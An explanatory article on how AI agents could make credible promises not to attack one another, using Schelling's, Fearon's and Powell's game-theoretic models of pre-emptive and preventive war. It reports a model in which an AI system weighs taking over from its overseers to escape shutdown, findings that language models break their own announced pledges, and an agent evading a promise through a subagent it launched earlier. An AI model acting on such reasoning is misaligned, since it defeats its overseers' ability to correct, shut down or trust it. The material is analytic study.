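# Credible promises of non-aggression between AI agents

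## What a credible promise not to attack is

A credible promise of non-aggression is a pledge not to attack that the other side has good reason to believe. Economists and political scientists have long studied such pledges between states, because two sides that both prefer peace can still go to war if neither can make its pledge believable. AI agents may come to face the same problem with one another. An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by taking actions over many steps, either on its own or for a principal, which is a person, company or state.

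Suppose two companies each run an AI agent that manages a large computer network, and each agent has found a way to shut the other down, such as locking it out of its servers or corrupting data it needs. Either would be an attack, which is an action meant to disable, take over or destroy another agent or the resources it depends on. Both companies do better if neither agent attacks than if both do. One agent now sends the other the message "I will not attack you." The sender gives up nothing by sending it, and an agent planning an attack would have every reason to send it too, so the receiving agent knows no more than before.

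### Promises and threats

In everyday speech, a promise offers something the other side wants and a threat offers something it fears. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Thomas Schelling, an American economist who applied game theory to nuclear strategy, defined a promise more precisely as a commitment to the other party in a bargain. Such a commitment is needed whenever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. A warning that one will fight back needs no commitment if the defender would fight back anyway. Schelling was more interested in threats that would also hurt the threatener, such as a costly strike over a few cents of pay. Once such a threat has failed to deter, the threatener has no reason to carry it out, and the target can see this in advance. The recipient of a promise can also waive it, whereas a threat is useless if its target can cancel it.

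Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly swear not to, and both would gain if the kidnapper could rely on the oath. But once free, the prisoner would have a strong reason to go to the police, so the kidnapper cannot safely release him. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could make his promise credible by committing a shameful act in front of the kidnapper, who could then use it to blackmail him if he informed.

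A threat also has to include a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" deters nobody without the unspoken assurance "And if you stop I won't." Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. He applied this to pre-emptive war, in which one side strikes because it expects the other to strike soon. An enemy that believes an attack is coming regardless has more reason to strike, and to do it quickly. Two agents could therefore both be able to retaliate severely and still lack assurance that if one holds back, the other will too.

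### When a promise deserves belief

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player. A player picks higher payoffs over lower ones, whether or not it has feelings about them. The table below gives the payoffs for agents A and B, with A's first in each cell. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses these numbers for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of two players whose separate interests lead both to a bad result.

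| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other player. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by attacking. So attacking is A's best response whatever B does, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing its choice alone. John Nash proposed it in 1951 as a general solution for games, as Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. The only equilibrium here is for both agents to attack and get 1 each, although both would prefer to hold back and get 3 each.

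In many confrontations, an agent would attack only out of fear that the other will. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harder test of a promise, because A gains by attacking even an opponent that it trusts completely. A's message "I will not attack you" does not change the payoffs in the table, so A still does better by attacking, and B can work this out.

B has reason to believe A's promise if keeping it is A's better choice when the time comes to act. Suppose A must forfeit 2 units whenever it attacks. Attacking a peaceful B then yields 2 where holding back yields 3, and attacking a hostile B yields −1 where holding back yields 0. Any forfeit larger than 1 makes holding back the better choice in both cases. A could also lose the ability to attack, and then it would keep the promise whatever it wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) covers both possibilities by defining a commitment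 as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or brings significant costs. It calls the commitment credible when other actors believe that the actor will follow through.

A party can be bound by a commitment that others do not believe. Schelling remarked of American pledges to defend allies that "if it is true, saying so does not always make it believed." The Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders. Yet Soviet leaders hardly mentioned it to outsiders, as Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how several powerful AI systems might bind themselves to one another. A threat that the enemy has not heard of cannot deter him. The opposite failure is the successful bluff, which others believe without good grounds. A credible commitment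 is therefore better understood as a pledge about future conduct that others have good reason to believe, based on something they can check.

Schelling's best-known illustration is an army that burns the bridge behind it. An enemy may keep advancing if he thinks the defenders will retreat. Once the bridge is gone, they can't retreat, and the enemy must decide whether to fight people who have no alternative. Burning the bridge makes the threat of resistance believable, but it doesn't reassure the enemy that the defenders will stay on their own side. To promise peace credibly, an agent has to give up its ability to attack, as if burning the bridge that leads to its opponent. In another of Schelling's examples, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy the island's usefulness.

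People mostly keep promises without burning anything, because they expect to meet again. Game theorists model this by repeating the game and multiplying payoffs by a discount factor γ for each round of delay. γ is a number below 1 that measures how much the future counts. Suppose both agents hold back until one of them attacks, and both attack in every round after that. Holding back forever brings 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − γ). Attacking once brings 4 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Holding back is at least as good whenever γ is 1/3 or more, which is not a demanding condition.

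This calculation assumes, however, that the victim can punish the attacker in the next round, which B cannot do if the attack disables it. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of nuclear war, which the parties fight only once. Leskelä adds that honesty in small matters is poor evidence of honesty in large ones, since an agent with long-term plans would behave well while the stakes were low, whatever it meant to do later. Third parties could still shun an attacker, but this protection may be fragile. When Moon and Conitzer modelled players who hear about betrayals through a social network, small changes in the conditions could move the whole group from full cooperation to none.

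### Kinds of commitment device

A commitment device penalizes breaking a pledge or makes it impossible. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) classifies these devices along three dimensions.

| Kind of device | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | Changes the incentives for keeping the pledge | A penalty for non-compliance |
| Hard | Removes an option | An invading force that burns its boats |
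| Unilateral | One party can set it up alone | A large "anchor tenant" that signs up early to a building project |
| Multilateral | Takes effect only if several parties consent | A legal contract |
| Unconditional | Fixes an action whatever others do | A large firm that adopts a technical standard for good |
| Conditional | Ties the action to what others do, or to events | US states that pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states do so |

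Burning one's boats is thus hard, unilateral and unconditional, while an ordinary contract with damages for breach is soft and multilateral. For peace, the distinction between conditional and unconditional commitments matters most. If A binds itself unconditionally to hold back and B believes it, B attacks and gets 4. If A instead commits to hold back if and only if B does, B gets 3 for holding back and 1 for attacking, so it holds back too. Dafoe and colleagues use the same argument to show that a conditional commitment by one player is enough to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but an unconditional one is not.

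Schelling had shown earlier that the number of promises the game requires depends on whether the agents move in turn or at the same time. If one agent moves first and the other can see what it did, only the second needs to bind itself, by promising not to attack if the first was peaceful. It doesn't need to bind itself to retaliate, because if attacked it already prefers the payoff of 1 from retaliating to the 0 from not retaliating. If both must move at the same time, both need enforceable promises.

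A party can sink money into a project or throw away a weapon without help, but binding itself to a pattern of responses is harder. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that this is why most conditional devices in society are multilateral. Leskelä sees a related problem with simple automatic mechanisms. Outsiders can easily understand them and therefore believe them, but they are too crude to express most of the agreements that parties would want, and they may fire by mistake. Weather anomalies have come close to setting off nuclear launches.

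Many commitment devices also depend on outside institutions. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation systems, trusted third parties, contracts and secure hardware, all of which exist to varying degrees for people and firms. Schelling observed that the right to be sued is one of a corporation's privileges, because nobody would lend to or contract with a company that could not be held to its promises. An AI agent without assets or legal standing lacks this privilege, so someone else may have to make the promise for it.

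### Who makes the promise

When an agent promises on its own behalf, its record is the obvious evidence of whether it will keep its word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-shot games where a public announcement preceded a private choice. The models departed from the announcement in about 56.6% of scenarios. The study assigned the announcements to give every model the same temptations, so the figure may be a weaker guide to how models treat their own pledges. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), the same group had three models announce their own intentions over ten rounds. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and bind nobody. Two agents from different developers might therefore exchange identical promises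 and understand them differently.

An agent may also promise something it cannot do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines this problem, building on an old point in the philosophy of language that a promise is defective if the speaker cannot perform the act. How an operator deploys an agent built on a language model determines what the agent can do. For example, an agent that keeps no memory between sessions may sincerely promise to leave a rival alone next month but have no way to recall the promise then.

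A principal can promise on its agent's behalf. If the principal is a company, the usual ways of making a promise credible apply, since a company can sign contracts and lose lawsuits. Delegation can even make the promise firmer. Schelling described negotiators who carry instructions they cannot change, and whose opponents know this. Similarly, a company might give its agent fixed orders never to attack. Such orders bind only as long as the company cannot secretly rewrite them, so it has to give up the power to order an attack. It can still let a human halt the agent, because that does not weaken the promise.

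But a principal's promise is only as good as its control over the agent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which concerns states that want to reassure each other about powerful AI, lists as an unsolved technical problem how one country could show another that its AI systems have the properties it claims. Adversarial attacks, inputs crafted to make a system misbehave, add to the difficulty because a system that complies today may fail to comply when an outsider manipulates it. Control research is directly relevant because it develops safeguards, such as monitoring what an agent does and restricting what it can access, that are meant to prevent serious harm even if the agent intends it.

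The hardest promise for an agent to keep is one it makes on behalf of its successors, the later versions or replacements that take over its work, or its subagents, the helpers to which it hands parts of a task. Well before language models existed, researchers on software agents distinguished what an agent can commit itself to from what it can commit others to, and *Empty Commitments* applies the distinction to language models. Human organisations face the problem too. One of Schelling's examples of a bargain that may fail involves a union that cannot bind itself to a no-strike pledge. An AI agent usually has less authority over its successor than a union has over its members, since the developer decides what the next version will be like.

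Subagents raise a different worry, which is that an agent could use them to get around its own promise. Leskelä points out that even if a rival could inspect an agent's internal workings completely, it would take a lot of resources to make sure that the agent had not secretly changed something in the world beforehand. An agent could promise never to attack, pass every inspection and keep the literal terms of its promise, while a subagent it launched a week earlier carried out the attack. A careful rival would therefore ask for a promise that covers whatever the agent has already set in motion as well as its own future actions.

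## Why agents that prefer peace may still strike first

In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, each agent would gain by attacking even a rival it trusted completely. But two agents that both prefer peace to a successful attack can also end up fighting, if each plans a pre-emptive strike for fear that the other will attack. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could reinforce each other until neither side could safely wait.

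In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would like to leave quietly, and the householder would be glad to let him. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and either belief gives him a reason to fire first. The two network-managing agents from the previous section are in a similar position if each can lock the other out of its servers, because an agent that waits too long may be unable to respond.

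### The strike game

Suppose agents A and B must each choose whether to strike or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | −10, 8 |
| **A strikes** | 8, −10 | 0, 0 |

If A is sure that B will hold back, A gets 10 by holding back and 8 by striking, so it holds back. If A is sure that B will strike, it gets −10 by holding back and 0 by striking, so it strikes. The same is true for B. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both strike. Both agents prefer the peaceful one. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt.

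A will rarely be sure what B will do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B strikes. If A holds back, it gets 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −10 with probability *p*, for an expected payoff of 10 − 20*p*. If A strikes, it gets 8 with probability 1 − *p* and 0 with probability *p*, for an expected payoff of 8 − 8*p*. Holding back is at least as good as striking as long as 10 − 20*p* ≥ 8 − 8*p*, or *p* ≤ 1/6.

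The same limit comes from comparing two mistakes. An agent that strikes a peaceful rival gives up 10 − 8 = 2. An agent that holds back against an attacker gives up 0 − (−10) = 10. The highest tolerable probability of attack is the cost of the mistaken strike divided by the sum of both costs:

(10 − 8) / ((10 − 8) + (0 − (−10))) = 2/12 = 1/6

Schelling's general rule is that A does better by waiting only if the odds of an attack are below the ratio of the two losses, which here is 1 to 5. So A may prefer peace to a successful surprise attack, be 80% confident that B is peaceful (odds of attack of 1 to 4), and still do better by striking.

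The limit depends on the payoffs. The table below shows how it changes with the value of a first strike, the payoff to an agent that is struck while holding back, or both.

| First strike against a restrained agent | Suffering a strike while holding back | Highest tolerable probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −10 | 2/(2 + 10) = 1/6 |
| 2 | −10 | 8/(8 + 10) = 4/9 |
| 8 | −4 | 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3 |
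| 2 | −4 | 8/(8 + 4) = 2/3 |

An agent with good backups might recover from an attack that would otherwise cripple it. That makes it less likely to strike first out of fear, so its rival also has less to worry about. Defences can also reduce the payoff from a surprise attack. Neither change requires the agents to know more about each other's intentions.

### Fear of the other's fear

A's estimate of *p* has to include both the chance that B is hostile and the chance that B is peaceful but strikes because it fears A. B's fear of A may in turn rest on a belief that A fears B. Schelling examined whether each round of this reasoning adds to the probability of attack, so that a small initial suspicion grows into a large one. He found that this "multiplier" does not arise between two rational players in the simplest case.

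He gave each player a fixed probability of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, accident or a misjudgement of its aims, and he assumed that both players knew these probabilities. Suppose that each agent in the strike game has a 10% chance of a malfunction that launches an attack. This is below 1/6, so neither agent would strike because of the malfunction risk alone. Each can work out that the other has reached the same conclusion, so neither has anything to fear beyond the original 10%. If B's chance of malfunction is 20% instead, A does better by striking. B can foresee this and strikes too, even if A's own chance of malfunction is zero. Under these assumptions, the risk of attack either stays at its original level or rises to certainty.

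The peaceful outcome also depends on the assumption that two players will choose mutual restraint when they can both see that it is best for them. Since mutual attack is also an equilibrium, each player needs some confidence that the other will hold back. Schelling concedes that the assumption is doubtful when peace is only slightly better than a surprise attack, because a player may attack just to be safe.

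Small risks can also add up over time and exceed the limit. If the agents take turns and each turn brings a 2% chance of a mistaken attack by B, the chance of at least one such attack over ten turns is about 18%, above the limit of 1/6. In Schelling's version with alternating moves, a player who faces too high a cumulative risk attacks at its first opportunity, because waiting only exposes it to the danger.

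Fear builds up gradually when players do not simply choose the better option. If an armed householder's trigger finger gets less steady as he becomes more frightened, an armed burglar who sees this also becomes more nervous, and each man's fear makes the other more likely to shoot. A committee can behave similarly if its members need different amounts of evidence before they vote to attack and chance affects who turns up.

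A calculating player can get into the same spiral through an unreliable warning system. Any alarm can miss a real attack or go off when there is none, and for a given budget, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. A player that becomes more afraid of attack will set its alarm to react to weaker evidence. This raises the chance that it will "retaliate" against an attack that never happened, which gives the other side reason to make its own alarm more sensitive. An AI agent that guards a network faces this tradeoff when it sets how unusual traffic must be to count as an attack.

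Both players would be better off with less sensitive alarms, but Schelling saw that an agreement to use them would be hard to enforce. Each side can perhaps inspect the other's equipment, but it can't see how much evidence the other will demand in an emergency. The victim also can't sue for damages if a breach leads to all-out war. He suggests changing the equipment instead. One side might visibly weaken its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or pay for a better alarm on the other side. He compares the players to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they can't do business until both locks are on.

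### When a first strike is worth more than peace

If the value of a first strike rises from 8 to 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, holding back is still worth 10 − 20*p*, but striking is now worth 12 − 12*p*. Striking is better by 2 + 8*p*, which is positive for every possible value of *p*, so the game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma. A gains 2 by striking even if it is certain that B will hold back, and it gains more the more likely it thinks B is to strike.

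Reassurance works by lowering *p*, so it can't produce peace here, and it can even endanger the agent that provides it. Suppose B gives up its ability to strike and proves this to A. When a first strike is worth 8, A holds back and both get 10, so one agent's commitment is enough. When a first strike is worth 12, A can strike without risk, getting 12 while B gets −10. Both agents then have to be bound, as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. Schelling adds that they would need enough time to reach an enforceable agreement before either moved.

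A weak penalty may also achieve less than it seems to. If each agent forfeits 4 whenever it strikes, the payoff from a first strike falls from 12 to 8, and the payoff from a mutual strike falls from 0 to −4. Each agent would then hold back if it trusted the other, but out of fear it would still strike if it thought the probability of being attacked was above (10 − 8)/((10 − 8) + (−4 + 10)), or 1/4. Only a forfeit of 10 or more makes holding back at least as good as striking whatever the other agent does.

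Better alarms can also remove the temptation to strike first. Suppose each agent's alarm stops half of all surprise attacks, and a foiled attack leaves both agents with 0. On average, a first strike now gives the attacker 6 and the victim −5, so an agent should hold back as long as the chance that the other will attack is no more than 4/9. Both agents need the alarm, since an agent without one is still worth attacking.

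An agent might gain more from a first strike than from peace because the victim controls something valuable, or because the agent expects to be weaker later (the motive for a preventive strike). A similar calculation can set an AI system against the people who oversee it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a system that earns a reward at each step, faces a constant chance of shutdown, and can give up a fixed amount of reward once to end that threat for good. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per step and the system's discount factor is 0.99, compliance is worth about 50 steps of reward, while a takeover is worth 99 steps minus the reward given up. When the system would lose nothing by confronting its overseers, they have reason to shut it down first, and Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible. The model assumes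 that a takeover always succeeds, which makes confrontation more attractive than it would be if takeovers could fail.

### How a few committed attackers affect everyone else

In Schelling's model, each player knows how likely the other is to attack without good reason. Rival AI agents may know much less about each other's aims. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied what happens when each player knows its own preferences but only the distribution of the other's. The players are states deciding whether to build new weapons, although Baliga and Sjöström suggest the model can also describe decisions to start a war. A small fraction of states will arm whatever their rivals do. The rest prefer that nobody arms, but would arm if they thought their rival would.

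The same reasoning applies to the strike game. Suppose agents differ in how much a first strike is worth to them, and the other payoffs are as before. Each agent knows what a first strike is worth to itself and the share of each kind of agent, shown in the table below, but not which kind it is facing.

| Value of a first strike | Strikes if the chance of attack is above | Share of agents | Running total |
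|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Always strikes | 5% | 5% |
| 9.6 | 3.8% | 15% | 20% |
| 8 | 16.7% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 44.4% | 40% | 100% |

The agents that value a first strike at 12 always attack, so every agent faces at least a 5% chance of attack. That risk is enough to make the agents with a value of 9.6 strike too, which raises the chance to 20%. The agents with a value of 8 then strike as well, which raises it to 60%. At that point, even the agents that would gain almost nothing from a first strike do better by making one. In this example, all the agents strike, although 95% of them prefer peace to a successful surprise attack.

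The outcome depends on how many agents are close to striking first. If only 5% of agents had a value of 9.6 and 50% had a value of 8, the chance of attack would stop rising at 10%, and the other 90% of agents could hold back.

Baliga and Sjöström state the general requirement as a multiplier condition, *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*. Here *c* is a state's cost of arming, *F*(*c*) is the share of states with that cost or a lower one, and *d* is the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival. A state that expects all states with lower costs to arm has an expected loss of *F*(*c*)*d* from staying unarmed, so it arms if that loss is at least *c*. When the condition holds at every cost, even a tiny chance that a state is committed to arming makes an arms race the only equilibrium. A uniform distribution of costs meets the condition, because there are always some states only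 slightly more peaceful than the ones that have already decided to arm. If low-cost states are rare enough, arming can stop spreading.

The theorem assumes that players reason flawlessly and know the distribution of types, so experiments are needed to tell whether language-model agents behave this way. The spread depends on mutual distrust, and Baliga and Sjöström show that it can't start if one player's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, both know that they both know them, and so on. So an agent that could prove its peaceful aims might protect both, provided that neither gains much from a first strike.

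They also found that talk can help, even though every player, even a committed attacker, would like the other to stay unarmed. A simplified version of the model has three types of state. A "very tough" state always arms. A "normal" state arms only if it is almost sure that its rival will. A "fairly tough" state wants to do whatever its rival does. Normal and very tough states send a conciliatory message, and fairly tough states send an aggressive one. After two conciliatory messages, normal states stay unarmed and very tough ones arm. After two aggressive messages, neither side arms, because each has learned that the other will match its restraint. If one message is conciliatory and the other aggressive, both sides arm.

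Very tough states send the same conciliatory message as normal states so that they can catch their rivals unarmed. Fairly tough states sound aggressive, accepting a greater risk of an arms race to learn what their rivals will do. Normal states sound conciliatory because sounding aggressive would only get them into more arms races. If committed types are rare enough, almost all pairs exchange conciliatory messages and then hold back, so the probability of an arms race falls from one to nearly zero. However, a normal state will occasionally trust an attacker.

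The scheme works only if both sides read the messages the same way, which agents from different developers may not do. Baliga and Sjöström also rule it out when the advantage of striking first is large, since the players are then probably in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It also can't fix an unreliable warning system, because false alarms don't come from doubt about the other side's aims.

In all these cases, fear leads to attack because an agent that expects an attack does better by striking than by waiting. When waiting is better, fear restrains the agent instead. Suppose that a mutual strike ruins both agents and gives each −20 instead of 0, while a first strike is worth 12. An agent that is sure its rival will strike would rather hold back and take −10. It strikes only if it puts the chance of attack below 1/6. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, show in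 a related bargaining model that aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other when conflict does little damage and the first mover has a large advantage, and discourages it otherwise. Reciprocal fear is thus most dangerous between agents that could disable each other quickly and with little damage to themselves.

### The case against striking first

The strike game has only two agents, but an open network may have many more, and some may care what A does to B. Suppose a first strike is worth 12, but there is a 25% chance that another agent will punish any striker with a loss of 20. The expected loss of 5 reduces the value of a first strike to 7 and of a mutual strike to −5. A will now hold back if it thinks the chance that B will attack is at most 3/8, whereas without the threat of punishment it would strike whatever that chance was.

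However, A may have no idea what the 25% should be, or even whether anybody else is there. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026), a recent preprint that other researchers have had little time to check, analyses this situation. It starts from the "Dark Forest" argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilisation should destroy any other it detects. Dam observes that autonomous agents on open networks face the same choice when they detect one another.

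In the model, agent A has found agent B close by and must choose whether to strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. A wants only to survive, and it compares these options by the expected number of time steps at whose start it still exists. A knows that there may be agents it has not observed. These may attack A, strike B or help A, and their response may depend on what A does. No attack is certain to succeed. Responses from farther away take longer to arrive, but A can never rule out an unseen agent near enough to respond at the next step.

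Dam asks how far A can trust a conclusion that it reached by thinking about B alone. Suppose that striking B would be the best course if no unseen agent acted, and let *m* be its advantage over the alternative in expected time steps. Let *a* be A's chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it, and *n* the number of later steps that A cares about. Striking remains the better choice under every belief that gives unseen agents at most this probability of acting:

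*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1))

Like the limit in the strike game, the formula divides the benefit of being right by the sum of that benefit and the possible loss from being wrong. Dam proves that *m* is always smaller than *a*(*n* − 1), so the threshold is below one half for every course.

The main example favours striking. B is known to attack A in every later step, and each attack has a 99% chance of destroying A. A's strike has a 90% chance of destroying B, and A has a 90% chance of surviving any step in which it isn't attacked. Over two later steps, assuming no other agent acts, A can expect to last 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it doesn't. This advantage of about 0.72 steps gives a threshold of 0.445. The threshold falls as A looks further ahead, because an unseen agent has more time to affect the outcome.

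| Later steps considered | Threshold | Threshold if no unseen agent would help A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

Above the threshold, there is some belief under which striking is the worse choice. The proof uses an extreme case in which unseen agents destroy B at once, then help A if it did nothing and attack A if it struck. Nothing A has seen rules this out. The last column shows how much the threshold depends on the help. It falls to 0.039 only if the helpers could make A almost certain to survive each step, and it stays a little under one half without them. The threshold also rises if A can assume that any response will be slow. Over six later steps, it reaches 0.768 if no response can arrive before the fifth. Agents on the same computer network could seldom count on such a delay.

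The result does not prove that striking first is a mistake. An agent that thinks others will quite likely act might still strike if it believes they would attack it whatever it did. Unseen agents can even make a strike more attractive. In one of Dam's examples, striking B reveals A to a weak attacker, whose attack leads a much stronger one to look for a target elsewhere. A can then expect to last 4.87 of seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it had neither struck B nor revealed itself.

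The threshold also applies to confident arguments for restraint or collaboration that consider only B, and Dam says that the results are not a recommendation for any course. The results undermine the claim that A should strike first simply because of what it knows about B. They don't cover an agent that knows every course but one would destroy it, so an agent certain that it would be destroyed unless it struck would still have an argument for striking.

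## How changes in power and goals undo an agreement

In the strike game, each agent could only hold back or strike. Real rivals can also bargain by offering each other money, computing power or a share of what they are competing for. Political scientists use the bargaining model of war to study why two sides that could settle a dispute this way sometimes fight instead.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the model with two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Both do better than fighting under any split that gives each more than $30.

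The same reasoning applies to any prize that two sides can divide. A does better by fighting only if a settlement would give it a share smaller than its chance of winning minus its cost of fighting, and the same goes for B. The range of splits that both prefer to war is therefore as wide as the sum of their costs. Both sides can see before the fight that a settlement would leave them better off, and Fearon asked what stops them from reaching one.

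Some prizes are hard to divide, such as sole control of a system that two agents both want. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that the two sides could still draw lots, with odds that match their chances of winning a war, and avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser of the draw has no reason to accept the result if it might still win by force. Powell concluded that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems, in which the sides can find a better outcome than war but can't rely on each other to stick to it.

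Another obstacle is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If both people in Fearon's example are sure they would win, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could try to correct the mistake by talking, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating their strength. An AI agent could prove its strength by revealing the weakness it would exploit in its rival, but the rival would then repair it.

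More information doesn't always bring peace, however. Powell points out that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims during 1939 and this made it more willing to fight. To explain such cases, he studied what happens when both sides know everything relevant about each other and still can't make a deal last.

### When one side expects to grow stronger

Suppose agent A is weaker than its rival B today but will soon run on a much better model. Both would gain if A could guarantee not to exploit its later advantage. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a Political Violence at Glance blog post about the same dilemma between states, explains that both sides would like such a guarantee but know it will mean nothing once the rising side is dominant. B may therefore attack before A becomes dominant.

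Fearon worked out when this happens. In his model, A demands a share of the prize in each period, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a fight takes the whole prize in every period from then on. A's chance of winning is *p*₁ in the first period and *p*₂ in every later one. Fighting also causes B a one-time loss of *c*. With the discount factor γ from the repeated game, a prize of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total.

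If B fights in the first period, its expected payoff is:

(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − γ) − *c*

If B keeps the peace, A will later demand as much as it can without provoking a fight. That leaves B with only what it could get by fighting from its weaker position, which is (1 − *p*₂)/(1 − γ) − *c*. The most that A can do to make up for this is to let B have the entire prize in the first period. Peace is therefore worth at most:

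1 + γ[(1 − *p*₂)/(1 − γ) − *c*]

B does better by attacking if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives Fearon's condition:

γ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − γ)²

Suppose that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.8, that γ is 0.95, and that fighting reduces B's payoff by 0.2, a fifth of one period's prize. The left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.0005, so B attacks. Fighting is worth 11.8 to B, while peace is worth at most 4.61. B would attack for any *p*₂ above about 0.42, so even a small expected rise in A's chance of winning is enough.

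A one-time cost matters little to B when the prize lasts forever. Even if the fight costs B 0.2 in every period, the right side of the condition becomes only *c*(1 − γ), or 0.01, and B still attacks if *p*₂ is above 0.43. Powell's assumptions make peace easier to keep. War permanently destroys a share of the prize, and the declining side makes the offers, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.6 to B, and B attacks only if *p*₂ is above 0.68.

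| Cost of fighting | Who sets the later terms | Smallest *p*₂ that triggers an attack |
|---|---|---|
| B loses 0.2 once | The rising side | 0.42 |
| B loses 0.2 in every period | The rising side | 0.43 |
| A fifth of the prize disappears for good | The declining side | 0.68 |

Powell shows that, in general, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the total the two sides would save by not fighting. The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Under his assumptions, if A's chance of winning jumps from 0.4 to 0.8 after one period, peace is worth at most 7.84 to B, which is less than the 9.6 it would get from fighting. If the same rise takes five equal steps, B can have the whole prize for five periods, and peace is worth about 10.1 to B. A would accept this because it expects to gain more by waiting until it is strong than by fighting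 while it is weak.

In Fearon's model, B attacks because it expects to have to accept bad terms, not because it expects A to attack later. He gives the example of Austria and Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia could have promised to leave the region alone, but once it was stronger, it would have had reason to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to tolerate it. Fearon also cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

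Even if B fully believes A's promise not to attack, B may still strike before A grows stronger. A could keep its word and still take over customers, data or computing power that B can no longer defend. To reassure B, A would also have to limit what it will demand once it is stronger.

Powell treats the pre-emptive strike as a version of the same problem. An agent that bargains when it could have struck first gives its rival the chance to strike instead, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. Suppose that in the $100 example whoever strikes first wins three times out of four. Striking first is then worth $55, so each side needs at least $55 to hold back, and $100 is not enough for both. Both would still prefer an even split to a fight in which neither had the first move, but neither can trust the other to settle for $50.

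### Sudden changes in the strength of AI agents

A state usually needs years to build up its army, but an AI agent can become stronger in a day if its principal installs a new model or rents more computing power. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that the length of the tasks AI models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles in less than five months. At that pace, an agent that gets its models six months before a rival could handle tasks more than twice as long. Handling longer tasks doesn't translate directly into a better chance of winning a fight, but an agent gets the whole improvement at once when it changes models, so a rival can't compensate it in small steps as it grows stronger.

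Computing power may also be both the prize and a source of strength. Fearon studied bargaining over territory that makes its owner stronger, such as high ground. He found that the sides never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power, even though each concession leads to further demands. The rising side demands exactly as much each time as its rival will tolerate. According to Powell, fighting can break out if one concession causes a large jump in power. When war destroys a fifth of the prize, the jump has to raise the rising side's chance of winning by at least 0.25 for this to happen. A concession of a few servers would rarely do that, but one that gave A enough computing power to train a far more capable successor might.

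A itself has reason to avoid such jumps, because they could provoke B to attack while A is still weak. Fearon notes that a rising side may do better by limiting its new strength or handing some of it over. Similarly, a European state that gained territory was once expected to let its rivals make compensating gains. A could delay its new model until B has one of similar strength, or let B use the same model. Another solution would be for B to bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, if it could, since A would then gain no bargaining power by growing stronger. But B would be committing itself to a war that it would rather avoid when the time came.

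### Power shift and type shift

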